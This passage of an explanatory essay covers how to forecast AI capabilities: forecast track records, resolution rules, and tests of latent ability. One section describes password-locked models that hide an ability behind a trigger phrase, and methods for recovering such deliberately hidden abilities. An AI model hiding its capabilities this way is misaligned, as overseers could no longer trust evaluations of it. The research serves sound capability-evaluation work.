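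An overlooked method may have mattered most on the OSWorld benchmark. A model can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface, which few people seem to have known. Pessimists' argument that language models are weak at interpreting screens doesn't apply to those tasks. The maintainers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result aren't strictly comparable.

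On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, forecasters overestimated progress, and they may have given too much weight to elicitation. The 71.7% reported for o3 was its best of five attempts at each problem, but the forecasting question allowed only one. The best eligible score that December was 62%, yet some respondents started from 72% and expected a quick rise to about 90%.

Better use of 2025's models probably would not have made that forecast correct. In Epoch AI's own runs, at least one model solved 87% of the problems, so even always picking the right model for each problem would have fallen just short of 88%. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar overshoot in the project's own scenario, which had predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

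### Novices in the laboratory

A 2025 trial shows the danger of using the virology result to raise every estimate of what AI can do in biology. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly split 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks with little instruction. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of mid-2025, some with their biology safeguards removed.

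Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
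| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters overestimated the AI group's success rate about fivefold. Roughly four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with roughly five of the 76 without it. These numbers are too small to rule out that the models helped a little, but they are strong evidence against the forecasts. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been well under 1%.

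Some of the error was unrelated to AI, since forecasters also overestimated how well people would do with only the internet. The rest came from overestimating how much the models would help novices. A model can outscore virologists on written questions about a failed experiment and still not enable a beginner to carry out an experiment.

Elicitation may have played some part, since novices may not know what to ask, and training in using the models might have improved their results. But the forecasters had to predict what these novices would achieve in eight weeks, so any ability the novices failed to draw out of the models did not count. Raising the estimate to allow for latent ability would have made it less accurate.

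A question in the AI Digest survey about whether models would help novices in biology had the opposite result. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", and Epoch AI counts this as having happened. OpenAI's threshold for "high" includes giving meaningful help to people with basic training. But a company bases such a rating on its own evaluations, whereas the trial counted people who finished the work.

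### Forecasts for 2026

Newer forecasts cover a wider range of tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made two predictions in each of five areas. Cotra gave each of the easier tasks about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and each of the harder ones about 20%. The scores below, from Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, are as of 13 August:

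| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
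| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make a game as good as some admired titles | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

If the probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should happen by the end of December. By mid-August, with more than four months left, two or three easier tasks and arguably one harder one had happened. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

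Cotra thought that an AI agent might already be able to organise the birthday party if someone built a more elaborate scaffold and paid for the computation, but that hardly anyone would do that for a children's party. If so, the ability stays latent because eliciting it isn't worth the money. That explanation doesn't work for the wedding, because people would pay well for an agent that could organise one. The absence of such a service is therefore better evidence that the agents aren't reliable enough.

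People did put in the effort for *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game. One project built a game-specific scaffold, which Cotra's rules would not have allowed. Its agents won 6 of 10 runs on the lowest difficulty setting and none of 21 runs two settings higher.

Cotra's clearest underestimate was about software. METR, the research organisation where Cotra works, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it about half the time. In January the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for the new Claude Opus 4.6, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts. The forecast then required only one more doubling in ten months, and Cotra raised it to over 100 hours. The 12-hour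 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once each.

A new model caused most of that surprise. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly describes several models in a row beating the author's expectations. It also gives a second reason, which is that agents with only moderately sophisticated scaffolds had completed some software projects that would take a person months or years. Cotra had noticed the same thing, and thought that agents could handle much longer tasks than their measured time horizons suggested if the specification was precise enough. Elicitation therefore helped on well-specified projects, though less than new training did.

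### The cases side by side

The causes in this table are judgements, and they refer to the models that existed when the forecasters answered. OpenAI's o3 affected the virology, FrontierMath and SWE-bench forecasts, so those three cases aren't independent evidence.

| Forecast | Outcome | Likely cause of any error |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the top virology team: mostly after 2030 | April 2025 | Untested ability, then an unreleased model |
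| Scores reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY: 7–44% | All happened | New training |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025, forecast in 2022: 2.3% and 8.6% | Happened | New training and an easy exam; by July 2025, only the method was missing |
| RE-Bench: 1.1 | 1.13 | Accurate, though some strong models were untested |
| FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% | Accurate overall; early answers missed an unpublished result |
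| OSWorld: 60% | 72.6% | New training, perhaps an overlooked method, and changed tasks |
| Cybench: 62% | 82% | New training and an outdated starting score |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025: 88% | 80.9% | Too high; some started from a best-of-five score |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025: 85% | 74.5% | Too high; expected faster progress |
| Novices completing laboratory tasks with AI: 27% | 5.2% | Too high; out of reach for novices using these models |
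| Time horizon at the end of 2026: 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Probably too low; new training |
| Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: 80% | Solved in July 2026 | No clear error |
| AI organises a child's party in 2026: 80% | Unclear in August | Possibly a method nobody has paid to develop |
| AI organises a wedding in 2026: 20% | Not met by August | No error so far; probably needs new training |

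## Reading the question's rules and the starting score

In the AI Digest survey above, some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified started from a score that the rules excluded, and those for Cybench started from an outdated record. Forecasters can avoid both mistakes without knowing anything about AI, so they should check the rules and the starting score before estimating anything else.

### What the small print covers

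Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column about prediction markets, describes resolution rules as small print that can depart from the common-sense question. One market asked whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, and its wording might technically cover a leader who missed a key meeting because he was stuck in a lift. On AI questions, the small print should answer the following:

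- **Models:** Does the question name one model, or does any system count, including unreleased ones and several models working together?
- **Prompt:** Is it fixed, or can people write their own?
- **Tools:** Can the model use a calculator, run code or search the web?
- **Attempts:** How many does it get, and who picks the answer to submit?
- **Compute:** Is there a limit on time, tokens or money?
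- **Reporting:** Whose result counts?
- **Dates:** By when must the model exist, and by when must somebody publish the result?

A question's rules need to specify more than the model's name. An article from the United Nations University describes giving GPT-5 the equation 10.9 = x + 10.11 inside Microsoft 365. GPT-5 answered −0.21 in "Work" mode, but in "Web" mode it wrote and ran some Python and got the correct answer, 0.79. A question about whether "GPT-5" can do school algebra could therefore resolve either way, depending on which mode the judge uses.

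The number of attempts can matter even more. According to Garry's List, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 eleven times on a research-level mathematics problem, and it succeeded once. If every run has a 1 in 11 chance, the model has a 9% chance of solving the problem in one attempt, 38% in five and 65% in eleven. (One success in eleven is thin evidence, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.)

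AI Digest's rules for FrontierMath, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, are unusually complete. They allow tools, scaffolds and other ways of getting more out of a finished model, as long as the computing costs no more than a person's wages for the same work. They rule out pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, because mathematicians have to commit to one answer.

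This last rule made a large difference. Late in 2025, traders on that market discussed an Epoch AI analysis in which 57% of the problems had been solved at least once across all runs of all models. The official result for the year was 40.7%. Repeated attempts and the pooling of models from different laboratories both contributed to the 16-point difference.

Another question on the same benchmark seems to have had stricter rules. On Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, one factor listed as lowering the odds was that the model couldn't use tools. The question resolved "no".

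### The A::B market and its fixed prompt

The market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* shows how a fixed prompt affects the price. The prompt must be the one in Taelin's original post with only the puzzle changed, whereas the $10,000 prize allowed any prompt. Without external tools, GPT-5 must solve puzzles of at least 20 tokens "with good consistency", as judged by the market's creator.

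The original prompt states the rules, works through an example and asks for a step-by-step solution, so the model would write out its reasoning anyway. But the prompt leaves out the long instructions that won the prize. One trader bought "yes", reasoning that GPT-5 would probably solve the puzzle because Claude 3 Opus had. Another pointed out that Opus had needed an engineered prompt, which they called "comically long and verbose", and doubted that GPT-5 would manage without one.

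The market *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* stood at 78% on 10 January 2025 and 79% on 2 July, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5. It is unclear how the creator later resolved the market.

The rules change the probability a forecaster should give. In January 2025, a forecaster might have been 95% sure that GPT-5 would solve 20-token puzzles with some prompt, and thought that if it could, there was an 80% chance the original prompt would be enough. They should have given 95% in a market that allowed any prompt and 76% in this one. If running code had been allowed, they could have gone to 99%, since a short program solves the puzzle. The gap between the first two probabilities should be smaller for models that reason at length before answering, because they depend less on a prompt to make them work carefully.

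The market also resolves as "N/A", which cancels the trades, if OpenAI releases no GPT-5 before 2030 or if GPT-5 has a built-in code interpreter that can't be turned off. The 78% was therefore the chance of success if the market wasn't cancelled. With a 10% chance of cancellation, the chance that GPT-5 would both appear and pass would be about 70%.

### Real gains that don't count

In August 2023, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH using Code Interpreter, a feature that let it write and run Python. The best eligible score at the end of June had been 69.6%. GPT-4's result came too late for Steinhardt's 2023 question, and it didn't count towards later ones either, because the rules didn't allow calculators.

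That rule was easy to miss because it appeared in an early 2022 comment under Barnett's question. A similar prediction, *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, avoided the problem by putting "no-calculator rule" in its title.

A good argument for the rule is that a program can try a thousand possibilities and find the one that works, which would turn many competition problems into tests of writing a short script. But people who use AI for mathematics can usually let it run code, so a score without code understates what they can do with it. Which score is more informative depends on what the forecast is for, though a forecaster has to answer the question as written.

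Rules about training data can exclude gains too. The research behind the 69.6% score also included a better way than majority voting to choose among a model's answers. This method added about ten points, but it relied on training data that Steinhardt's rules didn't allow.

Sometimes a gain would count under a question's rules, but nobody records it. In July 2022 Steinhardt listed better chain-of-thought prompting as one likely source of progress on MMLU. By the following summer such prompts were public and had worked on other benchmarks, and several other improvements looked likely to help. But nobody had formally documented the effect of any of these on MMLU, so the question resolved on the existing record, GPT-4's score with five solved examples in the prompt. A forecaster who is sure that a better method exists therefore still needs to estimate the chance that somebody will run the whole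 test with it and publish the score in time.

### Who reports, and by when

OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath using Python and an internal scaffold, more than double what Epoch AI measured with its own setup. Traders on Manifold argued about whether OpenAI's figure should count. One said that laboratories have every incentive to inflate their scores, and another said that using a better scaffold isn't cheating. Under the rules, the decision was AI Digest's, so traders needed to predict which figure it would accept.

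Dates cause similar arguments. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between two AI researchers, Paul Christiano, who gave a probability below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave one above 16%. The market covered AI built before the contest it was scored on. Traders disagreed about whether a gold-level score by o3 on the 2024 problems would count, since OpenAI built o3 after that contest.

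For the 2025 contest, Christiano's terms in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* required a credible public announcement about an AI built before 15 July 2025. It isn't obvious whether "an AI" means the model alone or the model with its scaffold. This matters for elicitation because someone could finish a scaffold after the cutoff for a model that existed before it, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

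A deadline can also apply to the evidence. In Taelin's side contest for the cheapest prompt, an entry that cost $1.85 to run lost to one that cost $2.76, apparently because the cheaper entry's test log arrived after the deadline.

Some questions use problems that haven't been published yet. *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* counts only the first five problems that Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, publishes after the model's release, so the model can't have memorised the solutions. There is also no starting score to look up, and the best substitute is to try a current model on the newest problems.

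### How old the starting score is

For less famous tests, the starting score often comes from an academic paper. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in such papers trail the best ones available. They searched a catalogue of academic work and found 112,303 papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and coding. An AI model sorted the papers, and two people checked a sample.

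The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each paper's gap is the score of the best model available to the public when the researchers ran their test, minus the score of the best model in the paper. The gap could be calculated for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. The top score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind the best one available.

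That figure depends on when the tests took place, and fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text disclosed this. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a test date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months.

Forecasters face a longer lag than either figure, because they read a paper after it comes out. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assumed that undated tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap was 14.84 points, or about fourteen months of progress. This is probably the most relevant of the three figures for a forecaster, and the gap keeps growing after publication.

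The gap is also widening by about 4 points a year, so if the best models improve by 12.5 points a year, the models in published papers improve by only about 8.5. A forecaster who extends a trend through published results will both start too low and expect progress to be too slow.

Suppose a new paper reports that "AI" scores 40% on a test, the forecasting question requires 80%, and scores on the test rise by 20 points a year. Starting from 40%, the milestone looks two years away. If the paper tested a model fourteen months behind the best current one, today's best model probably scores about 63%, and the milestone is about ten months away. If the paper also used a weak setup that lowered the score by ten points, the milestone is only about four months away.

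The audit doesn't show how large that last correction should be, because most papers leave out the necessary details. Among the 524 papers with full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21% reported whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% reported whether the models had any. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how nine downgrades could reduce a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%, but six of the steps are estimates and the three measured ones also switch to a different model, so the illustration is a poor basis for correcting a real score.

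As far as the audit could tell, papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the newest models than papers with positive ones, so a negative result also isn't a sign that the researchers used an old model. The forecaster has to look up the details of the particular paper, and the audit's reporting checklist is a good guide to which ones matter: the exact model version, the date of the test, the reasoning setting, the tools, the scaffold, the prompt and the number of runs.

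The correction for age is much smaller on benchmarks that laboratories report when they release a model, such as FrontierMath. Even so, in February 2025 the median of the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, which turned out to be 25 points too high.

### Rewriting an ambiguous question

Suppose someone had asked in early 2023, "Will an AI score at least 80% on MATH by 1 September 2023?" This could refer to a model's score under standard conditions or to the highest score anyone can get from a model.

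| Rule | Fixed-setup version | Best-setup version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One general model that the public can use | Any AI system, released or not |
| Prompt | Four worked examples, printed in the question | Any prompt that doesn't contain test answers |
| Tools | None | Python, but no internet |
| Attempts | One answer per problem | Any number of drafts, but one submitted answer, chosen without the answer key |
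| Compute | 4,000 tokens per problem | No more than a person's wages for the same work |
| Extra training | None | Any, except on the test problems |
| Reporting | The question's author runs the test | A public report with enough detail to repeat the test |
| Date | Model available by 1 September | Report published by 1 September |

GPT-4 scored 84.3% with Code Interpreter, which would have resolved the best-setup version of the question as "yes". The fixed-setup version would almost certainly have resolved as "no", since even the 69.6% record came from a GPT-4 model with extra mathematical training.

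If the author won't clarify the question, the forecaster also has to predict how the judge will read it. Someone who gave the best-setup version a 50% chance and the fixed-setup version 3%, and who thought the judge was 60% likely to choose the best-setup reading, should have answered 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 3%, or about 31%.

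## Testing whether a current model already has the ability

Once a forecaster knows what a question counts, the next step is to try the task on a current model. One failed attempt shows little, but there are better tests. The easiest is to have a public model attempt the task more times. The hardest requires a series of partly trained models, which few people outside a laboratory have.

### Repeated sampling

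A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. Someone who tries the problem only once or twice will nearly always see only failures.

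Coverage is the average pass@k over a whole benchmark, and the average success rate isn't enough to calculate it. A model that averages 2% on 50 problems might solve each problem 2% of the time, in which case its coverage at 100 attempts is about 87%. But if it always solves one problem and never solves the other 49, its coverage stays at 2% however many attempts it gets.

Researchers therefore sample each problem many times. They generate N answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn at random from the N would include a correct one:

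pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct answers out of 200, this formula gives 94% for k = 100. Putting the observed 2% into the simpler formula would give 87%, and its estimates are too low on average.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, used repeated sampling to test LLaMA-2 7B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, on the MATH benchmark. They fine-tuned it on about 7,500 practice problems, then sampled 256 answers to each of 500 test problems. Only 7.9% of the individual answers were right, but 72.0% of the problems had at least one right answer. GPT-4's first published score on MATH, with one answer per problem, was 42.5%.

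Li and colleagues concluded that the small model already had strong mathematical ability but couldn't show it consistently. When they fine-tuned it on up to 480,000 problems, its single-answer score rose to 40.6% while its coverage levelled off, which supports their view. But the ability was uneven across problems. If every problem had had a 7.9% success rate, 256 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so the unsolved 28% must have had much lower rates, possibly zero.

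Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended the method to 10,000 attempts and to programming tasks:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, lightly fine-tuned | MATH | 7.9% | 72.0% (256) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |
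| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite, faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250) |

A forecaster should doubt that Pythia-160M can really solve more than half of these problems, because it is about a tenth the size of the GPT-2 version that held the MATH record in 2021. MATH grades only the final answer, which is often a small whole number that a model can guess. A model that guesses correctly once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of getting at least one right answer in 256 attempts, and is almost certain to get one in 10,000.

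A working program is much harder to produce by luck than a correct MATH answer. None of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, which fits the idea that much of the 57% on MATH was guesswork. The models may also have seen too little code in training, as Brown and colleagues suspect.

Rare correct answers from better models seem to come mostly from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to grade-school math problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked harder problems from AIME, an American math competition, that a model without special reasoning training solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one properly reasoned solution. Six problems is a tiny sample,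 but a forecaster with one target task can do the same check in an afternoon.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes an automatic safeguard called Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the model's answers are correct. With τ at 5%, a model that guesses correctly once in 1,000 tries scores nothing, but so does a model that properly solves the problem 2% of the time. The right threshold therefore depends on the purpose of the test.

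### Picking out the right answer

A correct answer is of little use if nobody can tell it from the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on MATH: taking the most common answer, taking the one a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the success rate of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Taking the most common answer fails whenever a wrong answer appears more often than the correct one.

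For a forecasting question that accepts one answer per problem, this model's relevant score is therefore about 41%. A forecaster who used the 98% would repeat the mistake of those who started from o3's best-of-five score on SWE-bench Verified.

Coverage is much more useful when a program can check each answer. On SWE-bench Lite, 250 attempts per problem raised the share of solved problems to 56%, when the best single-attempt result was 43%. At less than a cent per attempt, the run would have cost about $540. But the checks were the benchmark's own tests, which a solver normally can't consult before submitting. For 11.3% of the problems, those tests could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. On CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct.

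One properly checked success is enough to establish that the model can do the task, and the success rate gives an idea of how many attempts it needs. Failures are less informative. If 100 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3%, but only with that prompt and those tools. (How far to lower the odds after a failed search comes later.)

### Giving an older model the newer model's task

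A retrospective test gives an older model a task that a newer one has just completed. It requires only repeated sampling, but it can't be run until the task has been completed once. If the older model succeeds, it had the ability before the newer model's result was announced, and the milestone could have come earlier if somebody had tried the task on it.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof from a new general-purpose reasoning model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). OpenAI presented it as a sign that AI systems had become better at holding together long chains of reasoning. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay about an OpenAI announcement of this kind, objects that a current model could already discover the result. The essay argues that to show a new model is more capable, OpenAI needs to show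 that previous models couldn't do the same. Otherwise the success might come from searching many open problems for one the model could solve, from an unusually easy problem, or from slightly better elicitation.

It is reasonable to ask for a control, but whoever reruns the older model after the announcement knows that a solution exists and may know what it looks like. Suppose a proof could start from any of 50 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and the older model succeeds in 40% of attempts when the prompt names that approach. If the model had to choose an approach at random, it would succeed in only 0.8% of attempts. A rerun that named the approach would therefore make the ability look 50 times easier to find than it was.

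A prompt can give the model a lot of help without mentioning an approach. Asking it to disprove a conjecture reveals that the conjecture is false, and stopping an attempt that is heading in the wrong direction gives a similar hint. Such help can also make the newer model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, about a 2026 mathematics test, says that staff suggested the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems a person chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

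A clean rerun would give an older model, whose training data predates the solution, only the original problem statement, with web search off. Both this model and the newer one that solved the problem should attempt it afresh, because the announced success may have been one lucky run among many. If the newer model then solves it in 15 of 50 attempts and the older one in 1 of 50, the older model had the ability, but new training made it much easier to find. If the older model fails all 50 times, new training probably mattered more, although another prompt might still have worked. If a prompt included hints, the tester should remove them and run it again, as Huang and Yang did for their Olympiad proofs.

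This test only works on milestones that a model has already reached, so a forecaster can run it on the most recent ones. If older models could have matched the last three records on a benchmark, the next record may also need only a better method.

### Recovering an ability hidden on purpose

Light fine-tuning means training the model briefly on the task and seeing whether its score jumps. It requires more from the tester, who needs access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, along with worked examples or some way of marking answers. To test how well this works, researchers need models whose true abilities they already know, so Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models.

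Without the password, which was the phrase "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", these models copy a much weaker one, usually Pythia-1B. The score with the password therefore shows how much there is to recover. The researchers tried to recover it by training on demonstrations and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers:

| Method | Task | Recovery |
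|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations | Programming, mathematics, multiple choice | Close to the full score |
| Good demonstrations | Explaining faults in code | Large improvement, but well short of the full score |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | All four tasks | Better than the weaker model, but often far below the full score |
| Reinforcement learning | Programming, explaining faults | Most of the lost performance |
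| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Much less, because the locked model almost never succeeded |

The last row matters most for forecasting. In one version of the reinforcement learning, the model wrote 640 answers, a program marked them, and the model trained on 64 of the best. The researchers repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 marked answers. If none of the first few hundred answers is right, the model has no correct answers to train on. When the researchers locked a model into giving random output, this training failed.

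Demonstrations of only part of the task were enough. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered the model's ability in the others just as well, even when each branch had its own password.

Two further results suggest that a natural ability could be harder to recover than a locked one. Training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks, so a little of the recovery came from weakening the lock rather than from the demonstrations. In a separate experiment with tiny models, those that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards.

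*The Elicitation Game* made the hidden ability harder to reach by training models with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal states a model relies on for the task. It then compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the circuit-broken models and ordinary password-locked ones, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

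Failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure after trying many prompts. Success after fine-tuning on a handful of examples is convincing evidence that the model already had the ability, since so few examples can't teach much. After 100,000 examples, the training may have taught it. The method is weakest for tasks that no person can do, such as unsolved mathematical problems, because nobody can write demonstrations and reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds.

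### Predicting abilities that need a larger model

Fine-tuning can also help forecasters when the current model lacks the ability. On some tasks, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then their scores start to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on the task makes scores start to rise in weaker models, and that the more examples are used, the weaker those models can be. They used this to predict when models would start to improve without fine-tuning.

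They measured a model's general strength by its loss, L, which is lower when the model predicts text better. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they described the score like this:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is how steeply it rises. They then fitted a curve for how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

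E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Following the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gives the prediction. In their experiments, they fitted it on partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks. To measure the lead time, they left out the strongest of the small versions and saw how early the method still worked:

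| Benchmark | Task | Lead, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 |

If the compute used to train leading models grew fourfold a year, these leads would equal between about six months and just over a year. That would be useful for a question with a one-year deadline. But these leads are the best cases, and on GSM8K one prediction between two successful ones narrowly missed.

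Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored between 0.04% and 0.16%. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but they couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion. They expect the method to work less well for agents that must combine many skills, and many of the milestones that people now forecast involve such agents. The method also takes many fine-tuning runs, and it predicts when scores will start to rise, not when they will reach a level such as 80%.

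It is unclear why fine-tuning makes the rise start earlier. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability that the small model already has, or it might speed up the formation of a new one.

### Whether later training brings out abilities or creates them

The same uncertainty has caused a long dispute about reasoning models. Developers train a base model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems to make successful answers more likely. If reinforcement learning only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, sampling the base model many times should show roughly what the finished model will be able to do.

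Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern also held for programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to succeed. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved.

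Training can improve a model's average while reducing its coverage. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average score rises from 16% to 47.5%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on written-out reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training, called distillation, can add abilities, while current reinforcement learning mostly draws on abilities the base model already has.

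Li and Liu argue that the name of a training method doesn't show whether it elicits an ability or creates one. They look instead at the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce within a realistic budget. Training elicits an ability if the behaviour was already in that set, and creates one if it adds the behaviour to the set.

On this account, reinforcement learning can create abilities when developers combine it with search or tools, and so can fine-tuning on examples from a stronger source. Li and Liu offer no experiments of their own, and their boundary depends on how many attempts someone can make. A behaviour that appears once in 1,000 attempts is accessible to someone who can make 10,000, but hardly to someone who can make only ten.

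Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. They counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter model they tested stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

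They also explain how rewarding only final answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use faulty reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. The average success rate is 27%. Sound attempts beat that average by 63 percentage points and faulty ones fall 7 points below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But this only works if the model already reasons soundly some of the time, which is consistent with the view that training brings out existing abilities. Their measurements support their reply better than this explanation does, but the measurements depend on the judge, and Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning in most of the rare successes they read.

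More direct evidence of new abilities comes from problems that the base model never solved. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began solving some of them early in reinforcement learning, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so its total coverage fell.

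Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training too long on problems the model can already solve. Developers typically sample eight answers per problem. If even one is right, the model's success rate is probably high enough that at least one of 256 attempts would almost always be right, so further training on that problem can't add to coverage. When the researchers trained only on problems the model failed all eight times, coverage rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

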